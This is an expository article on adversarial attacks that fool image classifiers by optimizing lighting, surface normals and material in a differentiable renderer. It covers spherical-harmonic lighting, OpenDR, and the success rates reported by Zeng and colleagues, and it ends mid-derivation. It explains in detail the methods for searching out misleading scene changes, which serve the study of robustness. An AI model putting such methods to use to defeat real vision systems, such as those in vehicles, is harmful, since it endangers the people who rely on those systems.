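# Adversarial lighting and reflectance: fooling image classifiers by optimizing the light and surfaces in a renderer

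## Changing the light and the surface instead of the pixels

An image classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that takes in a picture and assigns a probability to each class on a fixed list, such as 0.86 for T-shirt and 0.05 for sweatshirt. Its answer is the class with the highest probability. The network receives the picture as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers (red, green and blue), and most research on fooling classifiers has edited those numbers directly. Adversarial lighting and reflectance attacks instead change the scene that the picture shows. The attacker moves or recolours the light, tilts the surface or changes how it reflects, until the classifier names the wrong object. Researchers usually search for such a change inside a renderer, a program that computes a picture from a description of a 3D scene, because it describes lights and surfaces with numbers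 that an optimizer can adjust.

### Adversarial examples and the pixel norm-ball

An adversarial example is an input deliberately changed so that a model gives a wrong answer where a person would still give the right one. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) defines the term more loosely, as any input that an attacker designs to cause a mistake, whether or not it started out as a picture the model got right. An attack is targeted if it must produce one particular wrong answer, such as "dog" for a picture of a cat, and untargeted if any wrong answer will do.

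Most work on the subject fixes how far the pixels may move. Write $x$ for the original image, $\delta$ for the change, $f$ for the classifier, $y$ for the correct label and $L$ for the loss, a number that grows as the probability of the correct label falls. The attacker then looks for

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(f(x+\delta),\, y),$$

where $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single colour value. The images within this limit form the pixel norm-ball around $x$. A common choice is $\epsilon = 8/255$. Digital pictures usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the bound lets every value go up or down by at most 8 steps, about 3% of the full range.

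Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, motivated the limit with the precision of the data. An 8-bit image discards everything below 1/255 of the brightness range, so a sensible classifier ought not to react to changes smaller than that. They also gave a very cheap attack, the fast gradient sign method. It computes the gradient of the loss, meaning how much the loss rises for a small increase in each colour value, and moves every value by the full $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss:

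$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L).$$

Their explanation is that many small changes add up. Take a unit in the network that sums $n$ colour values with weights of average size $m$. If each value changes by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum shifts by $\epsilon m n$. For a picture of 32 by 32 pixels, $n$ is 3,072, so with $\epsilon = 8/255$ and $m = 0.01$ the shift is about 0.96, although no single value has moved by more than about 3% of its range. Changes with random signs mostly cancel. If the weights are of equal size, the typical shift is then $\epsilon m \sqrt{n}$, or about 0.017, which is 55 times smaller. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) describes a stronger version of the attack, projected gradient descent, which takes many small steps and after each one moves any value that has left the norm-ball back to its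 edge.

Defences against such attacks have improved but still often fail. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compiled the 98 defended models that the public leaderboard RobustBench lists for a bound of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Under attack, these models correctly classify 53.44% of the test images on average, and the best model reaches 75.28%.

It is unclear what those percentages imply outside the benchmark. Gilmer and colleagues point out that shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is hard to notice, yet for most pictures it is a large change in any of the usual norms. They also looked for a real product or service whose attacker would need an undetectable change, and found no compelling case. For example, someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. *Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls* (Liu, Tao and colleagues, 2018)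 grants that the pixel norm-ball is simple and well defined, but objects that pixels are measurements of light that has met the objects in a scene, and nothing that happens to light changes thousands of neighbouring pixels independently. *Adversarial Attacks Beyond the Image Space* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2017) mentions one physical interpretation of pixel noise, in which the attacker could be repainting each point of the object a very slightly different colour, a change that a lamp or a passing cloud could not produce.

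### How light, surface and camera make an image

The color a camera records at a pixel depends on the light reaching a point in the scene, the direction the surface faces there, how the surface absorbs and reflects light, and the camera's position. The textbook *Physically Based Rendering* (section 4.3, *Surface Reflection*) illustrates the surface's effect on light with a lemon, whose skin absorbs most blue light and reflects most red and green. In white light, the lemon looks yellow from every side, apart from a whitish highlight visible from some directions. With a mirror, nearly everything about its appearance changes with the viewing angle.

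The rendering equation puts all this into one line. James Kajiya and, independently, David Immel and colleagues introduced it to computer graphics in 1986:

$$L_o(p,\omega_o) = L_e(p,\omega_o) + \int_{H^2(\mathbf n)} f_r(p,\omega_o,\omega_i)\, L_i(p,\omega_i)\cos\theta_i \, d\omega_i$$

- $L_o(p,\omega_o)$ is the light that leaves surface point $p$ in direction $\omega_o$. For a pixel, $\omega_o$ points towards the camera.
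- $L_e$ is light that the point emits itself, which is zero unless the object glows.
- $L_i(p,\omega_i)$ is the light that arrives at $p$ from direction $\omega_i$.
- $\mathbf n$ is the surface normal, the direction perpendicular to the surface at $p$, and $H^2(\mathbf n)$ is the hemisphere of directions above the surface.
- $\theta_i$ is the angle between the normal and the incoming light. The cosine is there because slanting light spreads over a larger area and so lights each part of it less.
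- $f_r$ is the bidirectional reflectance distribution function, or BRDF.

The BRDF gives, for each pair of directions, how much of the light arriving from one the surface sends out along the other. A physically possible BRDF keeps its value when the two directions trade places, and it never lets a surface reflect more energy in total than it receives. (A single value may well exceed 1. The restriction applies to the integral.)

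The BRDF of a perfectly matte, or Lambertian, surface is a constant. *9.2 Diffuse Reflection*, from the same textbook, gives it as $\rho/\pi$, where $\rho$ is the fraction of incoming light that the surface reflects. Dividing by $\pi$ makes the total reflected light match that fraction. The fraction for each colour is the albedo, which in everyday terms is the colour of the paint. The model suits paper and matte paint fairly well but is less accurate when light hits the surface at a shallow angle. Liu and colleagues use it throughout, with the factor of $1/\pi$ included in the albedo.

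With a single distant lamp that delivers light of strength $E$ to a surface facing it, the integral for a Lambertian surface shrinks to

$$L_o = \frac{\rho}{\pi}\, E \cos\theta .$$

Halving the albedo, halving the lamp's intensity, or turning the surface normal from 0 to 60 degrees away from the lamp halves the pixel's brightness. The classifier receives only the product of the albedo, the lamp's intensity and the cosine of that angle. An attacker can therefore change the same pixel through the light, the normal or the reflectance, but these differ greatly in how many other pixels they also change.

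The full equation is hard to solve because the light arriving at one point has often bounced off another surface first, as when a red object tints its neighbours. *13.1 The Light Transport Equation*, also from the textbook, notes that formulas can solve it exactly only in very simple scenes, and that realistic renderers trace randomly chosen light paths instead. Researchers who need speed and clean derivatives may simplify the equation by counting only light that comes straight from a source and assuming that all sources are so far away that $L_i$ depends on direction alone. An environment map records this distant light from every direction. A short list of coefficients for spherical harmonics, which are smooth functions on the sphere, can approximate the map.

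### Sending the gradient back through the renderer

Zeng and colleagues describe the attacked system as one function inside another. Let $s$ be the list of scene parameters and $r$ the renderer. The parameters go through the renderer to an image $I = r(s)$, the image goes through the classifier, and the result gives a loss:

$$J(s) = L\big(f(r(s)),\, y\big), \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial s} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial I}\,\frac{\partial I}{\partial s}.$$

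Pixel attacks already use the first factor on the right, which comes from the classifier. The second factor describes how each pixel changes with a small change in each scene parameter, and a renderer that can compute it is called a differentiable renderer. The attacker takes a small step $s \leftarrow s + \alpha\,\partial J/\partial s$, renders the scene again, and repeats this until the classifier's answer changes or the search reaches its limit. The limit may apply to the change in the image or to the scene parameters. A limit on the scene parameters is called a parametric norm-ball.

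The chain rule also makes it plain why light is a clumsier tool than pixels. In the one-lamp scene, strengthening the lamp by $\Delta E$ raises pixel $j$ by $a_j \Delta E$, with $a_j = \rho_j \cos\theta_j/\pi$. If $g_j$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to that pixel, the loss changes by roughly

$$\Delta E \sum_j g_j a_j .$$

A pixel attack picks the sign of each change separately, so its effects add up to $\epsilon \sum_j |g_j|$. The lamp brightens everything it reaches, so the positive and negative $g_j$ cancel. Zeng and colleagues expected attacks on physical parameters to be harder for the same reason, since one parameter changes many pixels at once.

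Many good renderers give no derivatives at all. Blender, the open-source program that Zeng and colleagues used for their more realistic images, was one of these, and they estimated the slope by finite differences. They nudged one parameter up and down by a small $\delta$ and compared the losses:

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial s_d} \approx \frac{J(s + \delta e_d) - J(s - \delta e_d)}{2\delta},$$

where $e_d$ is 1 for parameter $d$ and 0 for the rest. This costs two renderings per parameter. Their object scenes had 14 parameters, covering light, colour, position and rotation, so one full gradient takes 28 renderings. Doing the same for every colour value of a 448-by-448 picture would take about 1.2 million evaluations of the classifier. Scene parameters are few, and that is what makes the method affordable.

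Evolutionary search needs no gradients, only a score for each candidate scene. CMA-ES, a common choice when there are only a few parameters, draws a batch of scenes from a normal distribution, renders and scores them, and then shifts and stretches the distribution towards the ones that mislead the classifier most.

### Access and transfer

In the white-box setting, the attacker knows the classifier's internals, including its weights, and can compute $\partial L/\partial I$ exactly. In the black-box setting, the attacker can only submit images and read the outputs, sometimes with a limit on the number of queries. The attacker runs the renderer in both settings, so access to its derivatives doesn't depend on access to the classifier. Finite differences and CMA-ES need only the classifier's output for each rendered image, so both also work against a black box that returns probabilities.

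A black-box attacker can also build an adversarial example on their own model and hope it also fools the target. Such transfer is common but usually partial. Goodfellow and colleagues measured it on handwritten digits with two networks, one of which they had hardened by training it on adversarial examples. The ordinary network misclassified 89.4% of the examples made against itself and 40.9% of those made against the hardened network. The hardened network misclassified 19.6% of the examples made against the ordinary one.

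For lighting, two further kinds of transfer matter more in practice. Light that fools a classifier from one camera position may fail from a step away, so an attack has to work across views to threaten anything that moves. Light that works in the renderer may also fail in front of a real camera, because the renderer may have ignored shadows or light bouncing between objects, no available lamp or projector may be able to produce the optimized pattern, and the camera adds noise and its own exposure.

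### What a success rate needs beside it

The practical importance of adversarial lighting depends on how often a realistic change of lighting alone flips a classifier's decision, and on how well results from a renderer hold for real photographs. For a long time, few people worked on either question. Hull, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *RenderBender*, surveyed 28 works on attacks that use differentiable rendering. Fifteen altered the texture of objects and only two altered the illumination. Hull and colleagues attribute this gap to a lack of tools for controlling light realistically across a whole scene.

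Researchers usually measure an attack by its success rate, the share of inputs the classifier initially got right for which the attack finds a wrong answer. This rate means little without the size of the allowed change. With no limit, the attacker can succeed every time by switching off the lamp, but a person could not name the object in the dark either. Sizes are also hard to compare, because lamp strength, rotation and albedo have different units. Zeng and colleagues therefore measured the change in the finished image, which puts all attacks on one scale but brings back the pixel distance that other researchers wanted to avoid.

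The success rate also depends on the starting images. For their tests with a differentiable renderer, Zeng and colleagues took the five correctly classified pictures with the highest confidence from each class, then dropped those that their second network got wrong. These are probably the hardest pictures to flip, so the same attack would very likely succeed more often on pictures that the network had only just got right. A low success rate does not prove that a classifier is safe, because the search may have missed changes that would fool it. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 proposed defences against pixel attacks that later turned out weaker than their inventors had reported.

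A random-change baseline measures how often random changes of the same permitted size fool the classifier. If optimized light succeeds on 30% of images and random light on 25%, the classifier handles lighting changes poorly in general and the optimizer has added little. If random light succeeds on only 1%, the optimizer has found lighting that ordinary weather and lamps would seldom produce.

Comparing against random changes matters more for lighting than for pixel noise. By the arithmetic above, a well-chosen change to $n$ equally important values has about $\sqrt n$ times the effect of a typical random one. That factor is 55 for the colour values of a small picture but only about 3.5 for a dozen lighting parameters. The random search should also get as many attempts as the optimizer. If one random lighting in fifty flips the classifier's answer on an image, a hundred independent draws will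 find a flip about 87% of the time. An optimizer that renders a hundred candidates therefore has to succeed more often than that to show that its gradient or evolutionary search helps.

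## Describing light with a few coefficients, 2001 to 2014

A dozen lighting parameters can stand for all the light around a matte object because most of the detail in that light barely affects the picture. Each point on a matte surface adds up the light from half of all directions, which blurs it so heavily that a small bright window and a larger, dimmer one give nearly the same shading. In 2001, *An Efficient Representation for Irradiance Environment Maps*, by Ramamoorthi and Hanrahan, showed that nine numbers per colour reproduce this shading with an average error of 1%. The paper was about computer graphics, but its formula also has very simple derivatives, which an attacker needs for a gradient search.

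### Spherical harmonics

Any sound is a sum of pure tones, and spherical harmonics do the same job for functions of direction. They come in bands, numbered $l = 0, 1, 2, \ldots$, and the functions in higher bands vary faster across the sphere. Band $l$ contains $2l+1$ functions $Y_{lm}$, with $m$ running from $-l$ to $l$. For a direction written as a unit vector $(x, y, z)$, the lowest bands are:

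- Band 0: the constant 0.282.
- Band 1: $0.489x$, $0.489y$ and $0.489z$.
- Band 2: $1.093xy$, $1.093yz$, $1.093xz$, $0.315(3z^2-1)$ and $0.546(x^2-y^2)$.

Band 0 sets the average brightness. Band 1 makes one side brighter than the opposite side. Band 2 adds patterns that are the same in opposite directions, such as a bright sky above and bright snow below with a dark horizon between them.

The functions are orthonormal: the integral of $Y_{lm}Y_{jk}$ over the sphere is 1 if the two functions are the same and 0 otherwise. To find how much of each function a given light $u(\omega)$ contains, one therefore multiplies the two and integrates:

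$$U_{lm} = \int_{S^2} u(\omega)\,Y_{lm}(\omega)\,d\omega, \qquad u(\omega) \approx \sum_{l=0}^{n}\sum_{m=-l}^{l} U_{lm}\,Y_{lm}(\omega).$$

Here $S^2$ is the full sphere of directions. Stopping after band $n$ leaves $(n+1)^2$ coefficients: 4 for $n=1$, 9 for $n=2$ and 49 for $n=6$. A coloured light needs a separate set of coefficients for each of red, green and blue.

### From an integral to a weighted sum

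For a matte surface under distant light, the rendering equation shrinks to

$$R(\mathbf n) = \rho \int_{S^2} u(\omega)\,\max(\omega\cdot\mathbf n,\,0)\,d\omega,$$

where $\rho$ is the albedo with the factor $1/\pi$ absorbed into it, the convention of Liu and colleagues. The factor $\max(\omega\cdot\mathbf n, 0)$, the clamped cosine, equals the cosine of the angle to the normal for light from above the surface and zero for light from below it.

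The clamped cosine depends only on the angle between $\omega$ and $\mathbf n$, so it looks the same from all sides of the normal. Every function of that kind has a compact expansion with a single weight $A_l$ for each whole band:

$$\max(\omega\cdot\mathbf n,0) = \sum_{l,m} A_l\,Y_{lm}(\mathbf n)\,Y_{lm}(\omega), \qquad A_l = 2\pi\int_0^1 t\,P_l(t)\,dt.$$

$P_l$ is the Legendre polynomial of degree $l$, so $P_0 = 1$, $P_1 = t$, and $P_2 = (3t^2-1)/2$. Liu and colleagues derive the same weights differently, by computing the coefficients for a normal along the $z$ axis and then rotating them to other normals.

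Now put both expansions into the integral. It becomes a sum over all pairs of one function from the light and one from the clamped cosine. Orthonormality removes every pair whose functions differ, and what remains is

$$R(\mathbf n) = \rho \sum_{l,m} A_l\,U_{lm}\,Y_{lm}(\mathbf n).$$

To shade a pixel, the renderer evaluates a few polynomials at the surface normal, multiplies each by its lighting coefficient and band weight, and sums the results instead of computing an integral.

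| Band $l$ | Functions in the band | Weight $A_l$ | Decimal value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | $\pi$ | 3.142 |
| 1 | 3 | $2\pi/3$ | 2.094 |
| 2 | 5 | $\pi/4$ | 0.785 |
| 3 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 9 | $-\pi/24$ | −0.131 |
| 5 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 13 | $\pi/64$ | 0.049 |

The weights are exactly zero in every odd band above the first. For odd $l$, the product $t\,P_l(t)$ is symmetric around $t=0$, so its integral from 0 to 1 is half its integral from −1 to 1. The full integral is zero when $l > 1$ because $t$ is $P_1$ and Legendre polynomials of different degree are orthogonal. In the even bands, the weights shrink roughly as $l^{-5/2}$.

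### How few coefficients are enough

Nine coefficients is a good place to stop because bands 0 to 2, which need nine, hold 99.2% of the clamped cosine's squared size, against 87.5% for bands 0 and 1, which need four. Game developers choose between the same two options. Activision's *ZH3 I3D Presentation Slides* describe four coefficients per colour as compact but not very accurate, and nine as accurate to within 3% on average for environment maps but "fairly heavy" at 27 numbers in total. Later attacks on face recognition relight faces with the same nine coefficients.

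For some lights, the nine-coefficient formula's error is much larger than average. The formula is less accurate for a spotlight than for the diffuse light on an overcast street. When the only light is a single distant lamp, it gives a surface exactly edge-on to the lamp 9% of full brightness, when that surface should be black, and makes a surface facing the lamp 6% too bright.

Computer vision researchers wanted the same result for a different purpose, to recognize an object under any light. They asked how much pictures of one object can vary when the camera stays still and only the light changes. Ronen Basri and David Jacobs answered this in *Lambertian Reflectance and Linear Subspaces* (2003). According to the summary in *Nine Points of Light*, they found that a weighted sum of nine basis pictures, one for each spherical harmonic in bands 0 to 2, closely approximates any picture of a convex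 matte object. Frolova, Simakov and Basri extended the analysis to objects of any shape and colour in *Accuracy of Spherical Harmonic Approximations for Images of Lambertian Objects* (2004). They derived a lower bound on the average accuracy when distant light sources are equally likely to lie in any direction.

Fewer than nine coefficients are enough for a single viewpoint. Earlier experiments had found that pictures of mostly matte objects lie very close to a five-dimensional space, and Ramamoorthi derived the main patterns of variation mathematically for convex matte objects in *Analytic PCA construction for theoretical analysis of lighting variability in images*. A camera sees only surfaces that face it, and over that half of the sphere some of the nine functions nearly duplicate each other. If $z$ points at the camera, for example, $z$ and $3z^2-1$ both rise towards the middle of the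 object. If an attacker has to fool only one camera, using a matte object and distant light, there are about five useful numbers to adjust per colour, compared with 150,528 in all for a pixel attack on a 224 by 224 picture.

### The derivatives of a pixel

The weighted sum is easy to differentiate. For one pixel,

$$\frac{\partial R}{\partial U_{lm}} = \rho\,A_l\,Y_{lm}(\mathbf n), \qquad \frac{\partial R}{\partial \rho} = \sum_{l,m} A_l\,U_{lm}\,Y_{lm}(\mathbf n), \qquad \frac{\partial R}{\partial \mathbf n} = \rho\sum_{l,m} A_l\,U_{lm}\,\frac{\partial Y_{lm}}{\partial \mathbf n}.$$

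The derivative with respect to a lighting coefficient depends only on the albedo and the normal, not on the light, so the renderer can compute it once per view and reuse it throughout the attack. The derivative with respect to the albedo is the shading the pixel would have if its albedo were 1. For the normal, only the part of the derivative perpendicular to $\mathbf n$ matters, because a normal always has length 1 and can only change direction.

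Suppose that a surface has albedo 0.5 and its normal points along $+z$. The light has a constant coefficient $U_{00}$ of 1 and a band-1 $z$ coefficient $U_{10}$ of 0.4, with all others zero. Raising $U_{10}$ by 0.1 changes the intensity by

$$0.5 \times \frac{2\pi}{3} \times 0.489 \times 0.1 \approx 0.051,$$

from 0.648 to 0.699. If an intensity of 1 corresponds to the top pixel value of 255, that is 13 levels, already more than the 8 levels that the common pixel norm-ball allows. A surface with its normal along $-z$ darkens by the same 0.051, from 0.238 to 0.187, while one facing sideways does not change at all. One coefficient has brightened the top of the object and darkened its underside, with a smooth transition between them.

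The other two derivatives, for albedo and for the normals, follow different patterns. Under the new light, raising the albedo from 0.5 to 0.55 brightens the pixel facing $+z$ by 0.070, or 18 levels, and doesn't change any other pixel. Tilting that pixel's normal by 10 degrees darkens it by only 1 level, because a surface is brightest when it faces the light directly, and small tilts from there hardly change its brightness. Tilting a normal from 60 to 70 degrees away from the $z$ axis darkens its pixel by 10 levels. An attack that changes the normals therefore has most of its effect where light hits the surface at a slant.

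These numbers depend on two conventions. A renderer that keeps the factor $1/\pi$ separate from the albedo would change the pixel by 4 levels instead of 13 for the same step in the coefficient. Ordinary image files also store brightness on a curve that gives dark tones more levels. On the standard sRGB curve, the surface facing $+z$ brightens by about 7 levels and the one facing $-z$ darkens by about 14. The same limit of 0.1 per lighting coefficient can therefore allow quite different pixel changes in two renderers.

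### Coefficients without effect, and light that cannot exist

Liu and colleagues later attacked classifiers using 49 lighting coefficients per colour, but the band weights imply that more than a third of these have no effect on a matte surface. Bands 3 and 5 contain $7 + 11 = 18$ of the 49, and their weights are zero. Of the 147 coefficients for all three colours, the remaining 93 can affect the image, many of them only slightly. If every coefficient may change by 0.1, the pixel facing $+z$ in the example can change by at most 0.128, or 33 levels, and bands 4 and 6 account for only 2 of those levels.

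The coefficients can also describe light that could not exist. Lamps add light and never subtract it, so $u(\omega)$ must be zero or more in every direction, but the shading formula accepts any numbers. If the light consists of bands 0 and 1 only and is brightest along $+z$, it is weakest along $-z$, where it equals $0.282\,U_{00} - 0.489\,U_{10}$. Keeping that value from going negative requires, again by calculation,

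$$U_{10} \le \frac{U_{00}}{\sqrt 3} \approx 0.577\,U_{00}.$$

The worked example, which ended at 0.5, satisfies this condition. One more step of 0.1 would violate it, and the rendered object would still look ordinary.

The condition is strict, though, because a short list of coefficients may be a truncated description of a real light. Sloan (2020) explains in *Deringing Spherical Harmonics* that strictly positive lighting can turn negative in some directions when its higher bands are removed. For a single distant lamp along $+z$, $U_{10}$ is $\sqrt3$ times $U_{00}$, which is three times the limit. For a sky that is evenly bright above the horizon and black below it, the ratio is 0.866. Everything in that sky beyond bands 0 and 1 lies in the odd bands that matte surfaces cannot show, so a matte object under it looks exactly as if it were lit by the two-band light that fails the test. A ratio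 between 0.577 and 1.73 is therefore a reason to look more closely, but no real light has a ratio above 1.73.

Graphics and vision researchers have found ways to enforce the condition with more bands. Sloan reduces the coefficients with a smooth window, chosen so that the result is positive everywhere. In *Non-negative lighting and Specular Object Recognition*, Shirdhonkar (2005) adds the condition to the search for the light with semidefinite programming, which keeps a matrix free of negative eigenvalues during optimization. An attack that limits only the size of each coefficient's change doesn't enforce the condition, so some of the lighting it finds may be impossible to build.

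### What the matte, distant-light model leaves out

The clamp in the cosine handles attached shadows, the dark side of an object that faces away from the light, but not cast shadows, where another object or another part of the same one blocks the light. In the model, for example, a nose casts no shadow on a cheek. According to *Nine Points of Light*, pictures with cast shadows still lie near a low-dimensional space, though of somewhat higher dimension. Low-dimensional search should therefore still work for such scenes, but with different patterns from the nine above. *Efficient and Differentiable Shadow Computation for Inverse Problems* later added soft shadows by approximating the blocking objects with spheres and describing both light and visibility in spherical harmonics. This method remains differentiable and avoids the computation needed to trace light paths.

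Highlights are also missing, which probably matters more for attacks. A highlight on a glossy surface is a partly blurred reflection of the light source, so it depends on fine detail in the lighting that matte shading averages away. Shirdhonkar notes that the appearance of shiny objects is much more sensitive to lighting than that of matte ones. A matte model may therefore underestimate how much lighting can change a picture of a car or a kettle.

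The assumption that every point on the object receives the same light fails for nearby lamps. With a lamp 1 metre from the centre of an object 20 centimetres deep, the near side receives about 49% more light than the far side from the inverse-square law alone. Desk lamps and projectors are often this close. Frolova and colleagues also examined the approximation under near light, which earlier analyses had not covered.

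Finally, the model leaves out light that bounces between surfaces, such as light that reflects off a pale floor and brightens the shadows under a chair.

Even with shadows, highlights and bounced light, the picture of a scene lit by two lamps is the sum of the pictures lit by each lamp alone, as long as the camera's brightness curve is applied after the sum. So an attacker who wants exact lighting derivatives from a more realistic renderer can render the scene once per coefficient and combine the results. Changes to shape and reflectance do not combine as simply, and a differentiable renderer saves far more work there.

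### OpenDR, 2014

Computer vision researchers had long differentiated particular rendering models by hand, for example to fit a 3D face to a photograph, but each new model required new derivations. Loper and Black (2014) released *OpenDR*, a general program that computes the derivatives automatically. They called it the first publicly available framework for differentiating image generation. They built it for inverse graphics, which means recovering shape, light and material from a picture. The user specifies how the rendered image depends on the scene and how to measure its difference from a photograph. OpenDR then computes the derivatives, and a standard optimizer uses them to adjust the scene.

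OpenDR represents objects as triangles. It calculates the brightness at each corner, or vertex, from spherical harmonics or point lights, blends these values across each triangle and multiplies by the surface texture. Its derivatives for light come directly from the chain rule, because changing the light never changes which surface a pixel shows. Derivatives for shape and position are harder, because a pixel at the edge of an object can switch from one surface to another when the object moves. An exact derivative there would need the colour of the surface hidden behind the edge. OpenDR uses a neighbouring visible pixel instead, and Loper and Black argue that this is close enough in practice.

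One of Loper and Black's demonstrations fitted a textured globe to a picture of the Earth. Nine coefficients described the lighting, with the first starting at 3, the second at 1 and the rest at 0. The optimizer first moved the globe into place, then adjusted its position, its rotation and the light together. A larger experiment recovered the body shapes of 23 people from a Kinect, a camera that also measures depth. It fitted thousands of parameters at once, including the lighting and a separate albedo for each vertex, and took about 7 minutes per person. Because a pixel gives only the product of light and albedo, many combinations fit the same picture equally well. They therefore penalized differences in albedo between neighbouring vertices, which favours attributing gradual changes in brightness to the light and the shape.

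Their timings suggest that such derivatives are worth having when there are many parameters. Finite differences were 1.75 times faster than OpenDR for six parameters and a picture of 640 by 480 pixels, but about 80 times slower for the positions of all 514 vertices. Finite differences also had trouble when an object rotated, because the same step size was too small for some pixels and too large for others. OpenDR did not support light bouncing between surfaces or derivatives for the values in a texture image, and Liu and colleagues later found that it ran out of memory above 3,500 variables.

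Loper and Black designed OpenDR so that users could apply any differentiable function to the rendered image. Their examples were edge filters and blurring. A neural network's loss is also differentiable, and if it replaces the distance to a photograph, the same optimizer searches for a scene that the network misclassifies.

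## The first attacks on normals, illumination and material, 2017 to 2019

Zeng and colleagues ran such a search in 2017 with a different renderer, and presented the final version in 2019 at CVPR, a large computer vision conference. They changed the surface normals, the light or the material of a rendered object until a classifier misclassified it. Changing the normals fooled the classifiers on almost 90% of the pictures. Changing the light fooled one classifier on 14% of the pictures and the other on 30%. These rates are weak evidence about realistic scenes, because the normals could take forms that no real surface has and the light could change only slightly.

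### A renderer with three inputs

The renderer came from photo editing. Liu, Ceylan and colleagues (2017), in *Material Editing Using a Physically Based Rendering Network*, wanted to show an object from a photograph in another material, for example to make a fabric sofa shinier. In their system, three trained networks estimate the normals, the light and the material from the photograph. A rendering layer, which is a fixed formula with nothing to train, then computes the new picture. Zeng and colleagues placed this layer in front of the classifier. It has three inputs:

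- A normal map gives the direction of the surface at every pixel as two angles. For a picture of 448 by 448 pixels, that makes 401,408 numbers.
- An environment map describes the light. Liu, Ceylan and colleagues used a grid of 64 by 128, or 8,192 directions.
- A BRDF with 108 parameters describes the material of the whole object.

For pixel $j$ and one colour, the layer adds up the light from all directions $i$ on the grid:

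$$I_j=\sum_i f_{ij}\,L_i\,\max(\mathbf n_j\cdot\omega_i,\,0)\,w_i,\qquad f_{ij}=\sum_{k=1}^{3}\left(e^{\kappa_k \max(\mathbf h\cdot\mathbf n_j,\,0)^{\gamma_k}}-1\right).$$

Here $w_i$ is the share of the sphere that grid cell $i$ covers, and $\mathbf h$ is the direction halfway between the light and the camera, which is where a mirror would have to face to reflect that light into the camera. The reflectance $f$ is a directional-statistics BRDF, a sum of three lobes that are all strongest where the normal lines up with $\mathbf h$. In each lobe, $\kappa$ sets the strength and $\gamma$ the sharpness, so the highlight shrinks from a broad sheen to a small, hard spot as $\gamma$ grows. Both coefficients vary smoothly with the angle between the light and $\mathbf h$, each along a curve described by six numbers. With two coefficients per lobe and three lobes for each of three colours, the reflectance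 has 108 parameters.

This layer can render glossy objects, which the nine-coefficient formula cannot. Both assume distant light and leave out cast shadows and light that bounces between surfaces.

Liu, Ceylan and colleagues also wrote out the derivatives by hand. For the light, the derivative is simply everything in the sum except $L_i$:

$$\frac{\partial I_j}{\partial L_i} = f_{ij}\,\max(\mathbf n_j\cdot\omega_i,\,0)\,w_i .$$

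Adding light from one direction changes every pixel whose surface faces that direction. Changing one of the 108 material numbers can affect every pixel of the object, while changing one normal affects a single pixel.

### The search, step by step

The attack is a version of the fast gradient sign method, applied to scene parameters:

1. Render the object, classify the picture and record the probability $Z_c$ of the correct class $c$.
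2. Compute the derivative of $Z_c$ with respect to every parameter under attack, going back through the classifier and then through the renderer.
3. Keep only the sign of each derivative and move each parameter by a fixed step in the direction that lowers $Z_c$. The step is 0.004 for normals and 0.003 for light and material.
4. Render the object again. If any pixel now differs from the original by more than 18 of the 255 intensity levels, cut it back to that limit.
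5. Classify the new picture. Stop if the answer has changed, and otherwise return to step 2, for at most 120 rounds.

Zeng and colleagues used only the signs of the derivatives because a few very large derivatives would otherwise outweigh the small ones. They also used momentum, which carries part of each update into the next. They kept the updates small so that the cut-off in step 4 would seldom apply.

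Their measure of the change in the finished picture, which they call perceptibility, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{WH}\sum_{j}\|\Delta \mathbf y_j\|^2},$$

where $W$ and $H$ are the picture's width and height and $\Delta\mathbf y_j$ is the change in the red, green and blue values of pixel $j$, on a scale from 0 to 1. Dividing by $\sqrt3$ and multiplying by 255 turns it into a typical change per colour value in intensity levels, which is easier to picture.

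### Results for objects and for questions about scenes

Zeng and colleagues attacked AlexNet and the deeper ResNet-34. Both networks had been trained on ordinary photographs, which look quite different from rendered objects, so the team trained them further on 500 renderings per class from ShapeNet, a large library of 3D models. AlexNet then classified 73.59% of new renderings correctly, and ResNet-34 79.35%. The attacks started from 233 images that both networks classified correctly.

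A second task used CLEVR, a set of computer-generated scenes with questions such as how many objects share a certain shape. The network under attack, IEP, turns each question into a small program that runs on the image and outputs one of 32 possible answers. Zeng and colleagues used 100 scenes for which IEP had answered every question correctly.

| What the attack changes | AlexNet | ResNet-34 | IEP on CLEVR | Typical change on ResNet-34, in levels |
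|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 100.00% | 99.57% | 96.33% | 0.8 |
| Surface normals | 89.27% | 88.41% | 83.67% | 1.4 |
| Illumination | 29.61% | 14.16% | 48.67% | 4.3 |
| Material | 18.88% | 3.43% | 8.33% | 8.1 |
| Normals, illumination and material | 94.42% | 94.85% | 90.67% | 2.4 |

Changing the light flipped ResNet-34's predictions for 33 of the 233 pictures (14.16%), and changing the material flipped 8. With so few pictures, the 95% confidence interval for light is roughly 10% to 19%. Changing the normals alone flipped 206 predictions, and changing all three inputs together flipped 221.

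Changing the light fooled AlexNet on 69 pictures, twice as many as ResNet-34. AlexNet may be more sensitive to light, but the choice of pictures also favoured ResNet-34. The pictures were ranked by ResNet-34's confidence, and AlexNet may have been unsure about some of them from the start.

The rate for light was much higher on CLEVR, at almost half, probably because misjudging one object among several is enough to change a count. Questions about material were no easier to attack through the material than other questions. Zeng and colleagues attributed this to a limit on visible change that was too tight to make rubber look like metal. Some of the wrong answers did not fit the question. For example, after one attack the network answered "no" to a question about an object's shape.

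### Normal maps that belong to no surface

A real surface seen from one camera position has one free number per pixel, its height. The heights determine the slopes and therefore the normals. A normal map has two free numbers per pixel, and most choices of them do not describe any surface.

Quéau, Durou and Aujol (2017), in *Normal Integration*, give the condition that separates the two cases. Let $z(u,v)$ be the height at position $(u,v)$ in the picture. The normal $\mathbf n = (n_1,n_2,n_3)$ fixes the slopes in the two directions:

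$$q_u=\frac{\partial z}{\partial u}=-\frac{n_1}{n_3},\qquad q_v=\frac{\partial z}{\partial v}=-\frac{n_2}{n_3}.$$

The order of differentiation makes no difference for a smooth surface, so the slopes must satisfy

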